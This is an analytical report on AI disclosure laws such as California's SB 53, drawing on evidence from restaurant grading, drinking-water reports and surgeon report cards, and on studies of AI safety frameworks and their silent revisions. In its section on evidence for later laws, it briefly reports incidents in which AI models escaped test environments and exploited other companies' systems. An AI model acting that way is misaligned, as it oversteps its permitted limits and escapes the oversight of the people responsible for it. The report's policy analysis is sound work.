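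This depends on protecting the right people. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The published framework may still help employees who aren't covered by the Act's own protections. A developer that breaks its framework also breaks the law, so California's general whistleblower rules could apply.

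Courts could use published safety frameworks as evidence after an accident. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it can consider what other companies in the industry do. If four developers publish a test for a particular danger and a fifth never runs it, the fifth will have to explain why. Bommasani and colleagues expect sound, independently verified practices to reduce a company's exposure to lawsuits, and companies with poor practices to be the most vulnerable. Developers that anticipate this have a reason to improve their practices before anyone is hurt.

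Industry practice can also protect careless companies. If all five developers publish weak frameworks, each can say that it did what the others did. A court may still find a whole industry careless, but the injured person then has to show that a better precaution was available, and the published documents may not help with that.

SB 53 also creates no new liability for harm, as Senator Scott Wiener's office said when promoting it, so injured people have to rely on existing law. Grossman suggested another solution for products whose quality is hard to check. A seller can guarantee against a failure that everyone would notice, such as a car breaking down. Buyers will distrust a seller who refuses, even if they cannot inspect the engine. An AI developer could similarly promise to pay for certain kinds of damage. This might work for a faulty business tool, but a catastrophe could cost far more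 than the developer owns, and a developer has less reason to be careful if it cannot pay for all the damage it promised to cover.

### Whether readers can understand and act on the documents

"Seeing without knowing", a 2018 article by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, questions the value of transparency for algorithms on the grounds that people can see information about a system without learning enough to hold anyone responsible for it. This objection is especially strong for frontier models. Their own developers do not fully understand them, so a company can publish everything it knows about a model's dangers and still leave out the most important one.

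The objection is weaker against the part of a framework that describes the company's conduct. A reader does not need to understand a neural network to ask who approved a release, whether outside testers took part or whether the company finished its tests first. The best reply to the objection about the model's own behavior is the independent testing that the working group recommended.

A related objection is that few people can do anything with the information. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who argue that most people find mandatory disclosures neither understandable nor useful. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) applies a similar test to SB 53 and rates it only "partial" for transparency. The Act produces a lot of disclosure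 but includes no way to check that readers understand it.

However, most people do not need to read these documents. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosure rules for intermediaries such as journalists, academics and nonprofit organizations, who can explain the disclosures to others. One good reader may be enough to find a flaw in a safety test. This argument is stronger for scrutiny and enforcement than for competition, because a company loses money only if customers change what they buy.

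Customers also cannot punish a company by switching to another if every capable model depends on the same questionable practice, as Shen and colleagues note. A customer may be able to choose a developer that is more careful about safety, but this does little to protect them from a less careful one. Bommasani and colleagues made this point by comparing AI with seat belts. Drivers can make themselves safer by wearing a seat belt, but nobody can opt out of the effects of AI on society as a whole.

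### Three gaps in disclosure rules

Shen and colleagues studied laws on training data, not safety frameworks, but the three "fallacies" they describe are useful for examining SB 53.

They call the first problem a specification gap, which means that lawmakers require information that does not serve the law's purpose. California's AB 2013 requires a general description of a model's training data, but a novelist who wants to know whether a company used her book needs to search the data itself. SB 53 has a similar gap. If the purpose is to let outsiders judge whether a model could help make a weapon, a summary of the company's assessment is not enough. Outsiders would need to know what the testers asked, how the testers scored the answers and how hard they tried to get around the safeguards. A summary is enough for a more modest purpose, such as showing that the company made an assessment.

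An enforcement gap appears when nobody has the authority, money and expertise to check compliance. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and the general consumer law that the state would probably use allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. SB 53 is stronger because it makes the Attorney General responsible for enforcement and raises the maximum to $1 million. Expertise is still a problem. Shen and colleagues warn that even American agencies with many scientists on staff found it too costly to verify large numbers of food labels. There are far fewer frontier developers than food products, so officials could read every framework closely, but each framework is much harder to verify than a food label.

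The third problem is an impact gap, in which companies publish accurate information and nothing changes. Disclosure works when readers change their behavior and this gives the company a reason to change its own. Shen and colleagues found three common obstacles: readers who cannot understand the information, customers without alternatives, and companies that respond to pressure by improving their documents more than their conduct. For example, after food companies had to disclose sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, since a company was less likely to be penalized for reporting too much than too little. An AI developer could likewise publish a long list of risks without indicating which ones worried it.

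### Vague promises and missing tests

SB 53 gives developers a particular reason to be vague, because they must keep the promises they publish. A company can break a promise such as "We will not release a model that gives correct answers to more than 20% of these questions", but it can almost always claim to have kept one such as "We will apply appropriate safeguards". Grossman used the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify because "best" has no exact meaning. Researchers have since measured how vague the published frameworks are and how companies revise them.

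The unravelling argument is a partial reply. Outsiders could assume the worst that is consistent with a vague statement, just as buyers assume that "at least six apples" means six. A developer with good safeguards would then have a reason to describe them exactly. But this works only if readers notice what is missing and the drawbacks of being precise are not too great. California increased those drawbacks for every developer by making promises binding. Lawmakers can deal with vagueness more directly by specifying what a framework must contain. Ziosi and her colleagues list the amount of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will affect California's risk management for years. New York's office already has the power to write rules on such questions.

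A developer can also avoid disclosing a bad result by not running the test. SB 53 does not prescribe particular tests, so a developer that suspects a test would go badly may leave it out of its framework without making any false statement.

Uncertainty about whether a firm has measured its safety undermines unravelling even when disclosure is free. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Suppose instead that each of the five AI firms has a 50% chance of never having measured its safety level, and outsiders can't tell which have. A silent firm may now be hiding a bad result or may have no result at all. Averaging over both possibilities, outsiders rate a silent firm at about 41. A firm that knows it is at 50 will disclose, but firms that know they are at 10 or 30 do better by staying silent and being rated at 41.

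One reply is that outsiders can run many tests after a release, so a developer cannot be sure of keeping a weakness hidden. A company that skipped an obvious test would look worse if somebody else found the problem. Outside testing gives no protection while the company uses a model only internally, and it may come too late if the model is already helping an attacker. Requiring specific tests would be more reliable, but it goes beyond disclosure, and somebody would have to keep the list of tests up to date.

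### The risks of candor

Disclosure can leave a developer worse off for testing its model carefully. Suppose two developers release equally dangerous models. One tests thoroughly and reports that the model gave worrying answers about pathogens, while the other runs a superficial test and reports no problems. Newspapers will write about the first developer, and if an accident happens, lawyers will quote its report in court.

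Shen and colleagues describe the same problem with training data. A developer that admits to using copyrighted books gives their authors evidence for a lawsuit, so it may prefer to risk a small penalty for saying nothing. The working group's claim that disclosure reduces exposure to lawsuits applies to a different kind of company, one that has taken good precautions and can use its published record in its defense. A company that has discovered a problem and not yet solved it has more to fear from disclosure, and the public most needs information from companies in that position.

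A mandate helps somewhat because every large developer has to publish, so none stands out merely for doing so. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith protects a company that reports honestly but turns out to be wrong. Neither provision removes the advantage of running weaker tests.

Lawmakers could also keep the most sensitive findings confidential, as California does with assessments of internal use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on outside evaluators who work inside a developer, explains that developers may be more willing to host a review if nothing about it becomes public. But they then face no public pressure to deal with serious concerns, and outsiders cannot judge the quality of the review. A compromise would let the developer correct factual errors and request redactions while the evaluators keep control of the published report. This seems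 better than complete secrecy if the developer cannot use redactions to hide an unfavorable conclusion.

Publication could also help attackers. Bommasani and colleagues replied that developers can describe a risk in general terms without explaining how to exploit it, especially if people have already demonstrated it in other models. For specific weaknesses, they recommended following computer security researchers, who warn the companies able to fix a flaw before publishing it. They doubted that secrecy would keep AI systems safe for long, since others may find the same flaws.

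This approach suits a flaw that a developer can fix. It works less well for a model with freely downloadable weights, because the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. It also does not help with information about pathogens, which remains dangerous after the developer fixes the model. In such cases there is a good argument for sending the details only to the government and publishing no more than the conclusion.

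The group also thought that people exaggerate the conflict between openness and other interests. AI developers disclosed so little in 2025 that they could publish much more before giving away anything valuable, and competitors already knew some of what the public did not. This argument is persuasive for the first disclosure laws, but it weakens as lawmakers ask for more detail, because the least sensitive information will already be public.

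### Evidence for later laws, or a substitute for them

Disclosure may also help lawmakers who have not yet decided what safety rules to write. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53's measures as "evidence-generating". If published frameworks show that most developers already run a certain test, legislators can require it of the rest with little added burden. They can also set a standard for a kind of safeguard if incident reports show that it keeps failing. Officials can use the documents to decide which companies to investigate first.

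For this to work, legislators have to receive useful evidence and act on it in time. Bommasani and colleagues noted that Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, but the US government did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968. They warned that society has only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI.

Some critics fear that disclosure will replace stricter laws. They warn of "transparency washing", in which companies and politicians can cite published documents as proof of progress while nothing important changes. Bommasani and colleagues answered that public documents let journalists, researchers and advocates keep up the pressure, and that governments should plan in advance how to analyze disclosures and base decisions on them. This planning is more important than the public pressure, since a legislature can easily ignore a document it never planned to use.

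California has continued to regulate AI since passing SB 53. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Newsom signed two bills in September 2026 to set standards for outside AI auditors and create a register of them. On 18 November he recommended state safety standards and mandatory independent testing, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These steps are evidence against the fear that a disclosure law would satisfy politicians and end the debate.

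The recommendations are weaker evidence that lawmakers learned what to do from disclosure. They followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in other companies' systems. The working group had also called for independent assessment before SB 53 became law. It is unclear how much the documents filed under the law contributed. Officials could read the confidential incident reports during 2026, but the state's first public summary of them is not due until January 2027.

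## What disclosure rules achieved in other industries

Restaurants, water utilities and hospitals have faced disclosure rules for decades, and economists have found mixed results. Violations of drinking-water standards fell after American utilities had to report them to customers, but report cards on heart surgeons seem to have harmed some of the sickest patients.

Most of the evidence comes from natural experiments, in which a government changes a rule in one place and researchers use another place for comparison. They subtract the change in outcomes in the comparison place from the change in the place with the new rule. This method, called difference in differences, gives the right answer only if outcomes in both places would have changed by the same amount without the new rule. This assumption was a problem for the best-known study of disclosure.

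### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, CBS 2 News in Los Angeles broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county's Board of Supervisors voted to make restaurants display in their windows a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. The rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could see the result.

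*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reported that restaurants' inspection scores rose by about 5% after their hygiene grades were disclosed. Restaurants with an A earned about 5% more revenue than those with a B, whereas revenue had not responded to hygiene scores before. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. The fall in admissions was the most important result, because inspectors might have raised the scores by marking more generously.

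Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grading. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators cited the illness result in 61% of the local debates they identified. The researchers had believed the result themselves, and had planned to use hospital admissions to measure the effect of a grading system they were designing for Seattle. They then discovered that admissions vary so much by chance that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect, so they went back to the Los Angeles data to find out why the effect had been so clear there.

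The reason was a salmonella outbreak in the mid-1990s, when contaminated eggs, apparently from one large ranch, sickened people across Southern California. Cases were already falling when Los Angeles introduced its grades. Northern California had no such outbreak, so it had no similar fall in cases. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of the state, using data that began in 1995, after the worst of the outbreak.

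The apparent effect of restaurant grading in Los Angeles depends heavily on the comparison. In 1998, hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California, a gap of 16.5 percentage points in favor of grading. But reported salmonella cases fell more that year in neighboring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants (from 20.3 to 12.0 per 100,000 people), than in Los Angeles (from 20.0 to 16.1).

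Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test, which applies the original method to places where nothing changed. It produced an apparent 24% fall in admissions for the rest of Southern California, compared with 27% for Los Angeles in their replication. They also found a problem with Jin and Leslie's use of other digestive illnesses as an additional comparison. The equation was valid only if these illnesses followed the same trend as foodborne illness outside Los Angeles, but one was rising and the other falling. When Ho and colleagues corrected this and used Southern California as the comparison, the effect disappeared.

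Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in the same issue of the journal that they still found a pronounced decline compared with northern and central California, but they accepted that it was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, thought this implausible. Admissions fell by a similar amount across all of Southern California within the first quarter of 1998, yet the region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and inspectors needed months to grade more than 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles alone. Handan-Nader and Ho's argument seems stronger, since the outbreak explains both the timing and the geography.

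Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, and nobody has overturned them. But without the hospital data, it is much harder to show that kitchens became cleaner. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group at Harvard, notes some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time. It also cites other work in which Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

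A later result from New York City looks more encouraging. After the city began grading restaurants, its salmonella rate fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state, according to a study reported in Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018). The study again compares one city with the rest of its state, so an unrelated change in the regional food supply could produce the same pattern.

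The evidence that customers respond to hygiene information is stronger, particularly when they see it while choosing where to eat. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, found that posting hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages reduced purchase intentions by 12% for low-scoring restaurants, relative to others. A warning shown only for the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and those restaurants became less likely to receive a second warning.

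### Drinking water and toxic chemicals

The best evidence that disclosure can improve conduct comes from water utilities, whose customers have almost no choice of supplier. In 1996, Congress required every community water system to produce a yearly report on contaminants and violations of federal limits, starting with the report for 1998. Systems with at least 10,000 customers had to mail the report. Those with 501 to 9,999 had to publish it, for instance in a local newspaper, and smaller ones only had to provide it on request.

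*The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) tracked 517 drinking water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Requiring larger utilities to mail reports to their customers reduced total violations by 30% to 44% and the more severe health violations by 40% to 57%. A large utility had previously committed about one violation every two years, so the drop in total violations meant roughly one every three years.

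In *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) repeated the analysis with more than 46,000 water systems. They estimated that disclosure cut health violations by about 33%, and the improvement lasted for at least four years. Having to disclose seemed to matter more than the method of disclosure, and the additional effect of mailing was less certain than in Massachusetts.

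Baker and colleagues also checked whether utilities had improved one figure at the expense of another. Disinfectant kills bacteria but leaves by-products that may cause cancer, so a utility could avoid an embarrassing bacterial violation by adding more disinfectant. They found no sign of this. They could not rule out that utilities sampled water when or where they expected good results, which earlier research had observed. They also had no group of systems entirely exempt from the new duty, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the reports from the effects of other changes in the 1996 law.

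It is unclear why the reports worked. Customers could not switch utilities, and even if they switched to bottled water for drinking, a utility would lose only about 3% of household sales. In *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, Bennear and Olmstead thought political pressure was the most likely explanation, because utilities already had to monitor violations and report them to the state, so they learned nothing new by compiling a report for customers. But in the national data, the effect did not vary with customers' income or politics, as it probably should have if angry customers were responsible. Baker and colleagues therefore thought it more likely that measuring and reporting had led utilities to improve their own processes, but they had no data on those processes to test this.

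The Toxics Release Inventory is a better-known example, but the evidence for its effect is less conclusive. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American factories must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by a little under half between 1988 and the end of the 1990s.

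It is hard to test the common claim that publicity caused the fall in reported releases, because factories across the country started reporting at the same time, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Other environmental rules were tightening in the same years, and some production was moving abroad. Factories also estimate many of their own figures and report them in pounds, so a company can look cleaner by revising an estimate, or by replacing a large amount of a mild chemical with a smaller amount of a more dangerous one. The inventory is reasonable evidence that companies dislike appearing at the top of a published list, but much weaker evidence of how much disclosure reduced the danger.

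### When disclosure makes things worse

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, and later each surgeon's. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases would not look incompetent. But a surgeon examining a patient can see risks missing from the state's data, and can protect a good rating by declining to operate.

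Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this behavior in the records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994. They also followed everyone hospitalized with a heart attack, whether or not a surgeon later operated, because report cards were unlikely to affect who had a heart attack. Studying only people who had surgery would have been misleading, because a surgeon who turned away the sickest patients would seem to have improved.

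Compared with other states, New York and Pennsylvania saw bypass surgery shift toward healthier patients, whose previous hospital spending was about 4% to 5% lower. Surgeons performed more operations overall, but the increase was entirely among healthier patients. Patients who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack did worse. Their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and their rate of repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, from 5.5%. The evidence on deaths was weaker and depended on when New York's report cards were assumed to have taken effect.

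In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards. On the positive side, very ill patients became more likely to reach teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run. Hospitals may have needed longer than the study period to make deeper improvements.

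Other researchers found benefits. NBER's *Medical Report Cards and Hospital Quality* summarizes a study of New York by David Cutler, Robert Huckman and Mary Beth Landrum. After the state flagged a hospital for high mortality, its adjusted death rate fell by 1.2 percentage points over the next 12 months, a large drop given the average of 2.55%. Some of this drop may be luck, because a hospital that has an unusually bad year tends to do better the next. Flagged hospitals also lost about 10% of their bypass operations, all among healthier patients.

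These findings can be consistent. A hospital may improve its care for the patients it accepts while other patients no longer get the operation they need. Its published death rate would reflect the better care but leave out the patients who went without the operation.

Having to disclose a conflict of interest can also change the advice people give. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants estimated the value of coins in a jar. They saw the jar briefly and from a distance, but received advice from someone who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. Advisers who were rewarded for high estimates exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive than when they could keep it secret. Participants who were told about the incentive discounted the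 advice, but not by enough, and their estimates were worse than those of participants who weren't told.

The researchers suggested that advisers who had given a warning exaggerated both because they felt freer to do so and because they wanted to offset the skepticism they expected. Participants were playing for small sums with strangers, so professional advisers with a reputation to protect may behave better. The experiment is good evidence that a warning can fail to protect the people who receive it, but weaker evidence of how a company would respond to publishing its own safety record.

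### Learning instead of public pressure

Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, found that report cards on Pennsylvania's surgeons reduced deaths more by showing surgeons how they compared with their peers than by making them compete for patients. The usual argument for report cards is that patients will choose better surgeons. Kolstad estimated how many patients each surgeon stood to gain or lose after the report cards came out, and separately how much surgeons learned from the published ratings about their performance relative to their peers. Competition for patients accounted for an additional fall of about 3% in the state's adjusted death rate, and the response to learning how they compared was about four times as large.

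Kolstad attributed the larger effect to surgeons' wish to do their work well. He found some selection of patients on characteristics that the state's adjustment ignored, but thought it was too small to explain the improvement. If he is right, a regulator might achieve most of the benefit by giving surgeons detailed results, and publishing them would matter less. However, Pennsylvania published its ratings, so his data cannot settle this. Some surgeons may have improved because they knew colleagues and neighbors could read the ratings.

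American aviation has tried something close to the private version. In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction for approaching the airport. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 and asked NASA, which does not regulate airlines, to run it. Pilots, controllers and others can report mistakes and near misses in confidence. NASA removes the names, looks for patterns, sends out alerts and publishes the anonymous reports. In return for a prompt report, the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation. The public cannot use the system to compare airlines, and it was not designed for that purpose.

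Flying became much safer over the following decades, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, and no country tested the reporting system against a comparison group. The case for the system is mainly that its method is sensible. It collects reports of the many mistakes that hurt nobody and passes the lessons to people who could make the same mistakes. Pilots would probably report far fewer mistakes if each report went to a newspaper or a prosecutor.

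### The conditions for success

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argued that disclosure works when people can use the information in decisions they already make, and when companies notice those decisions and respond. This would explain why a letter grade in a restaurant window changes behavior more easily than a long report. Ho and colleagues point out that the book relied on the Los Angeles study for its model case. That study's most important result has since not held up.

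In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider doubted that better design could fix most disclosure laws. They argued that people meet too many disclosures to read them all, often lack the background to understand them, and would frequently prefer to let someone else decide. In their view, lawmakers keep passing such laws because the laws cost the government little and rarely provoke opposition. They had earlier called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure", though at one point they treated the Los Angeles restaurant hygiene grades as an example of simplification that worked.

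The re-analysis therefore strengthens Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument, but the water reports are evidence against it. Hardly any customers can have studied the chemistry in those reports, and those who did could not switch suppliers, yet violations fell by about a third. The argument is persuasive for disclosures that depend on ordinary readers, but weaker where having to report changes how an organization runs itself or where a few specialists read the disclosures on everyone's behalf.

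Four conditions come up repeatedly in these cases: a standard measure, users who can switch, harms frequent enough to be counted, and a check by someone other than the company. The table compares them with California's SB 53.

| Condition | Restaurants | Drinking water | Bypass surgery | AI developers under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard measure | Inspection score and letter | Federal limits for about 90 contaminants | Death rate adjusted for patients' health | None; developers choose their own tests and thresholds |
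| Users who can switch | Yes | Hardly | Often, when surgery is not urgent | Customers can; other people at risk cannot |
| Frequent, visible harms | Frequent, but hard to trace to one restaurant | Thousands of recorded violations a year | Deaths that states can count every year | Rare or not yet seen |
| Independent verification | County inspectors | State oversight of utilities' own tests | State agencies calculate the ratings | None required |

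### How AI developers compare

None of these studies covered AI developers, so applying their findings to AI relies on analogy. Of the four conditions, California's law differs most from the successful cases on the ones those cases met best.

The most obvious gap in AI disclosures is the lack of a standard measure. A water customer can see when a utility has exceeded a limit that applies to all utilities. Someone who reads two AI safety frameworks may find that the companies tested for different dangers, used different questions, and set thresholds that cannot be compared. Illinois's machine-readable summaries will be easier to compare, but the underlying tests will still differ.

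A standard score could be gamed, as the surgeons showed. Their ratings depended partly on which patients they accepted, and an AI developer's results depend partly on how hard its testers try to get around the model's safeguards. If the state published a league table, a developer could improve its rank by testing less aggressively. Anyone designing a common measure would have to standardize the testing effort as well as the questions, and have someone check both.

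Customers of AI companies can switch, at least among the few firms with the most capable models, but most of the people a catastrophe would hurt are not customers. The water reports suggest that the ability to switch matters less than it seems, since water utilities improved even though they are local monopolies. Diners can easily choose another restaurant, yet there is no reliable evidence that restaurant grades improved health.

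A more serious difference is that catastrophic harm is rare. Los Angeles averaged 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year in the late 1990s, and Ho and colleagues still warned that chance variation in the figures could hide a substantial effect. If AI caused one catastrophe every 20 years without a disclosure law and one every 25 years with it, that 20% reduction would be very valuable, but nobody could detect it within a working lifetime. Researchers will have to judge the AI laws by something more common than catastrophes, as they judged the water reports by violations instead of illnesses.

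Near misses would be the natural events for AI developers to report, and aviation shows how to collect them. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly excludes them. Employees may also hesitate to describe a mistake when the Attorney General can see the report and the law does not guarantee leniency for honest errors. An AI version of the aviation system would need a wider definition of an incident, and reports would probably have to go to a body that does not also impose penalties.

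SB 53 also lacks independent verification. In Los Angeles, county inspectors visited restaurant kitchens unannounced, but no official makes comparable visits to AI laboratories. Outside testing may not be essential for improvement, since the water utilities tested their own water, but federal rules specified what they had to measure and the maximum levels allowed.

Those binding limits may be the most important difference. Restaurants had to meet health codes and utilities had to meet federal water standards before anybody published their results. Bennear and Olmstead stressed that the reports complemented regulation of water quality, and left open whether disclosure could replace it. The American AI laws have no such standard behind them, apart from the promises developers write for themselves. A utility that could set its own limit for lead could end its violations by raising the limit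 instead of removing lead from the water.

AI developers can still learn from having to measure and report, and learning of this kind is the explanation that best fits the water data and Kolstad's surgeons. The largest companies may have less left to learn this way, since several already did both voluntarily. New or less careful developers have more to gain. All developers can also learn from one another's mistakes if they hear about them. After the United crew's narrow escape, only United's pilots heard the warning. California's yearly summary of incidents could spread such warnings among AI developers if it is detailed enough for one developer to recognize another's failure in its own systems.

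## What studies of published safety frameworks have found

Researchers who compared AI developers' safety frameworks found that most are vague and that companies often change their promises without clearly saying so. In eight revisions that companies published explanations for, they fully announced just over a third of the important changes. These studies examined documents, so they cannot show whether companies keep their promises or whether their models are safe.

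Before most companies had published a safety framework, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed seven criteria for evaluating them, each graded from A to F, in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. They hoped that public comparisons would encourage companies to compete to improve their frameworks, but left the grading to others.

### How firm the promises are

The most detailed grading so far comes from SaferAI, an organization that rates how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised to publish one under the Seoul commitments. Six other companies had made the same promise but had not published a framework.

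The researchers scored the frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the practice, 50% if it covered it moderately well and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. The researchers gave lower scores to tentative wording such as "we may consider" than to commitments such as "we will".

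The median overall score among the twelve companies was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Best answers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks and deciding how much to accept | 17% | 39% |
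| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap between typical and best practice was widest in governance, where AI companies could copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear plants have long had. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods for analyzing AI risk may not exist yet, which would explain why even the best answers on risk analysis scored low. The combined score may overstate what a leading developer would realistically promise, because on 16 of the 65 criteria the best answer came from a company outside the five leading developers. One of these companies, G42, promised yearly external audits of its compliance. A company gives up little by making a strict promise if its models are unlikely to become dangerous enough for the promise to apply.

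All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Their frameworks mostly used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them. A company could instead state, for example, that it accepts less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage. Outsiders could then argue that 1% is too high, or compare it with another company's figure.

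Nine companies scored zero on searching for previously unidentified kinds of risk. The median score for measures against loss of control, one of the main dangers that prompted the American laws, was 6%. Anthropic, for example, promised to develop "an affirmative case" that a model was safe but gave no plan for it. Vagueness about these measures may reflect real uncertainty, since researchers do not yet know which ones would work.

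Companies did better at describing how they decide whether to release a model, and ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on this. But executives usually made the decision and kept a lot of discretion. OpenAI's framework made its leadership responsible for all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Some companies measured their own risk against their competitors'. Meta's threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely" enable an attack, so a model might not have crossed it if a rival had already released an equally dangerous one. If several companies use such rules, each can lower its standards because another has done so.

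The criteria describe an ideal that no AI company has reached, so a score of 18% is less bad than it sounds. They also come from an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, and another group might have chosen different ones. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check their judgments. A company earns points for having a process, whether or not the process is good. For example, it could score well for defining a danger threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model.

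### How companies revise their frameworks

Precise commitments are less useful if a company can change them without anyone noticing. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two companies' safety frameworks and found that several commitments had become weaker. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that oversaw its safety decisions, but its next version mentioned only an "appropriate governance function". xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places. Neither company clearly justified its changes, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had learned something or wanted more freedom.

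In *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how often this happens. Zhu collected every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks and whatever each company had published about its revisions. Seven of the companies had issued more than one version. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, counting as a commitment any statement in which a company undertook to do something, whether worded as strongly as "must" or as weakly as "may".

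Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Simple rewording did not count. Zhu then asked what somebody would learn by reading only the company's own account of the revision, and sorted the changes into three groups:

- **Announced:** the account reveals that the commitment changed and in which direction. Meta's list of changes said that its response to a high-risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."
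- **Partly announced:** the account mentions the subject but not the direction or substance of the change. Microsoft went from reviewing its framework every six months to every twelve, and its list mentioned only "adjusting the update cadence".
- **Silent:** the account does not identify the change at all. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. The next version left this to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the twelve items in its list of changes mentioned it.

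The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. Zhu calculated a strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as silent, and a lenient rate, which does not. If a company makes 20 material changes and announces 7, partly announces 7 and does not announce 6, its strict rate is 13/20, or 65%, and its lenient rate is 6/20, or 30%.

Companies published an account for eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. They announced 140 of these changes, partly announced 134 and did not mention 118. The strict rate, which counts both partly announced and unmentioned changes, was 64% (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%). The lenient rate, which counts only unmentioned changes, was 30%. The strict rate is more useful to a journalist who reads only the company's announcement, and the lenient rate to a researcher who will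 follow up a hint by comparing the two texts.

Counting individual commitments may exaggerate the problem, because a company could describe the changes to a whole section in one sentence. Zhu therefore repeated the calculation, counting each changed section once. The strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

These rates exclude the other four revisions, all by xAI, because xAI published no account of any of them. Treating all 88 material changes in those revisions as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. The latest of the four dates from June 2026, when California already required large developers to publish a justification for material changes. Zhu found no justification for that revision, but this alone does not prove a violation, since the Act does not define a material modification and Zhu could have missed a statement.

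### Whether revisions weaken the frameworks

Zhu also found that 230 (75%) of the 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of which came from a single revision by Meta. If every new commitment counted as a strengthening, the share would fall to about 48%. The findings are therefore strong evidence that companies loosened many existing commitments, but weaker evidence that their frameworks became less demanding overall.

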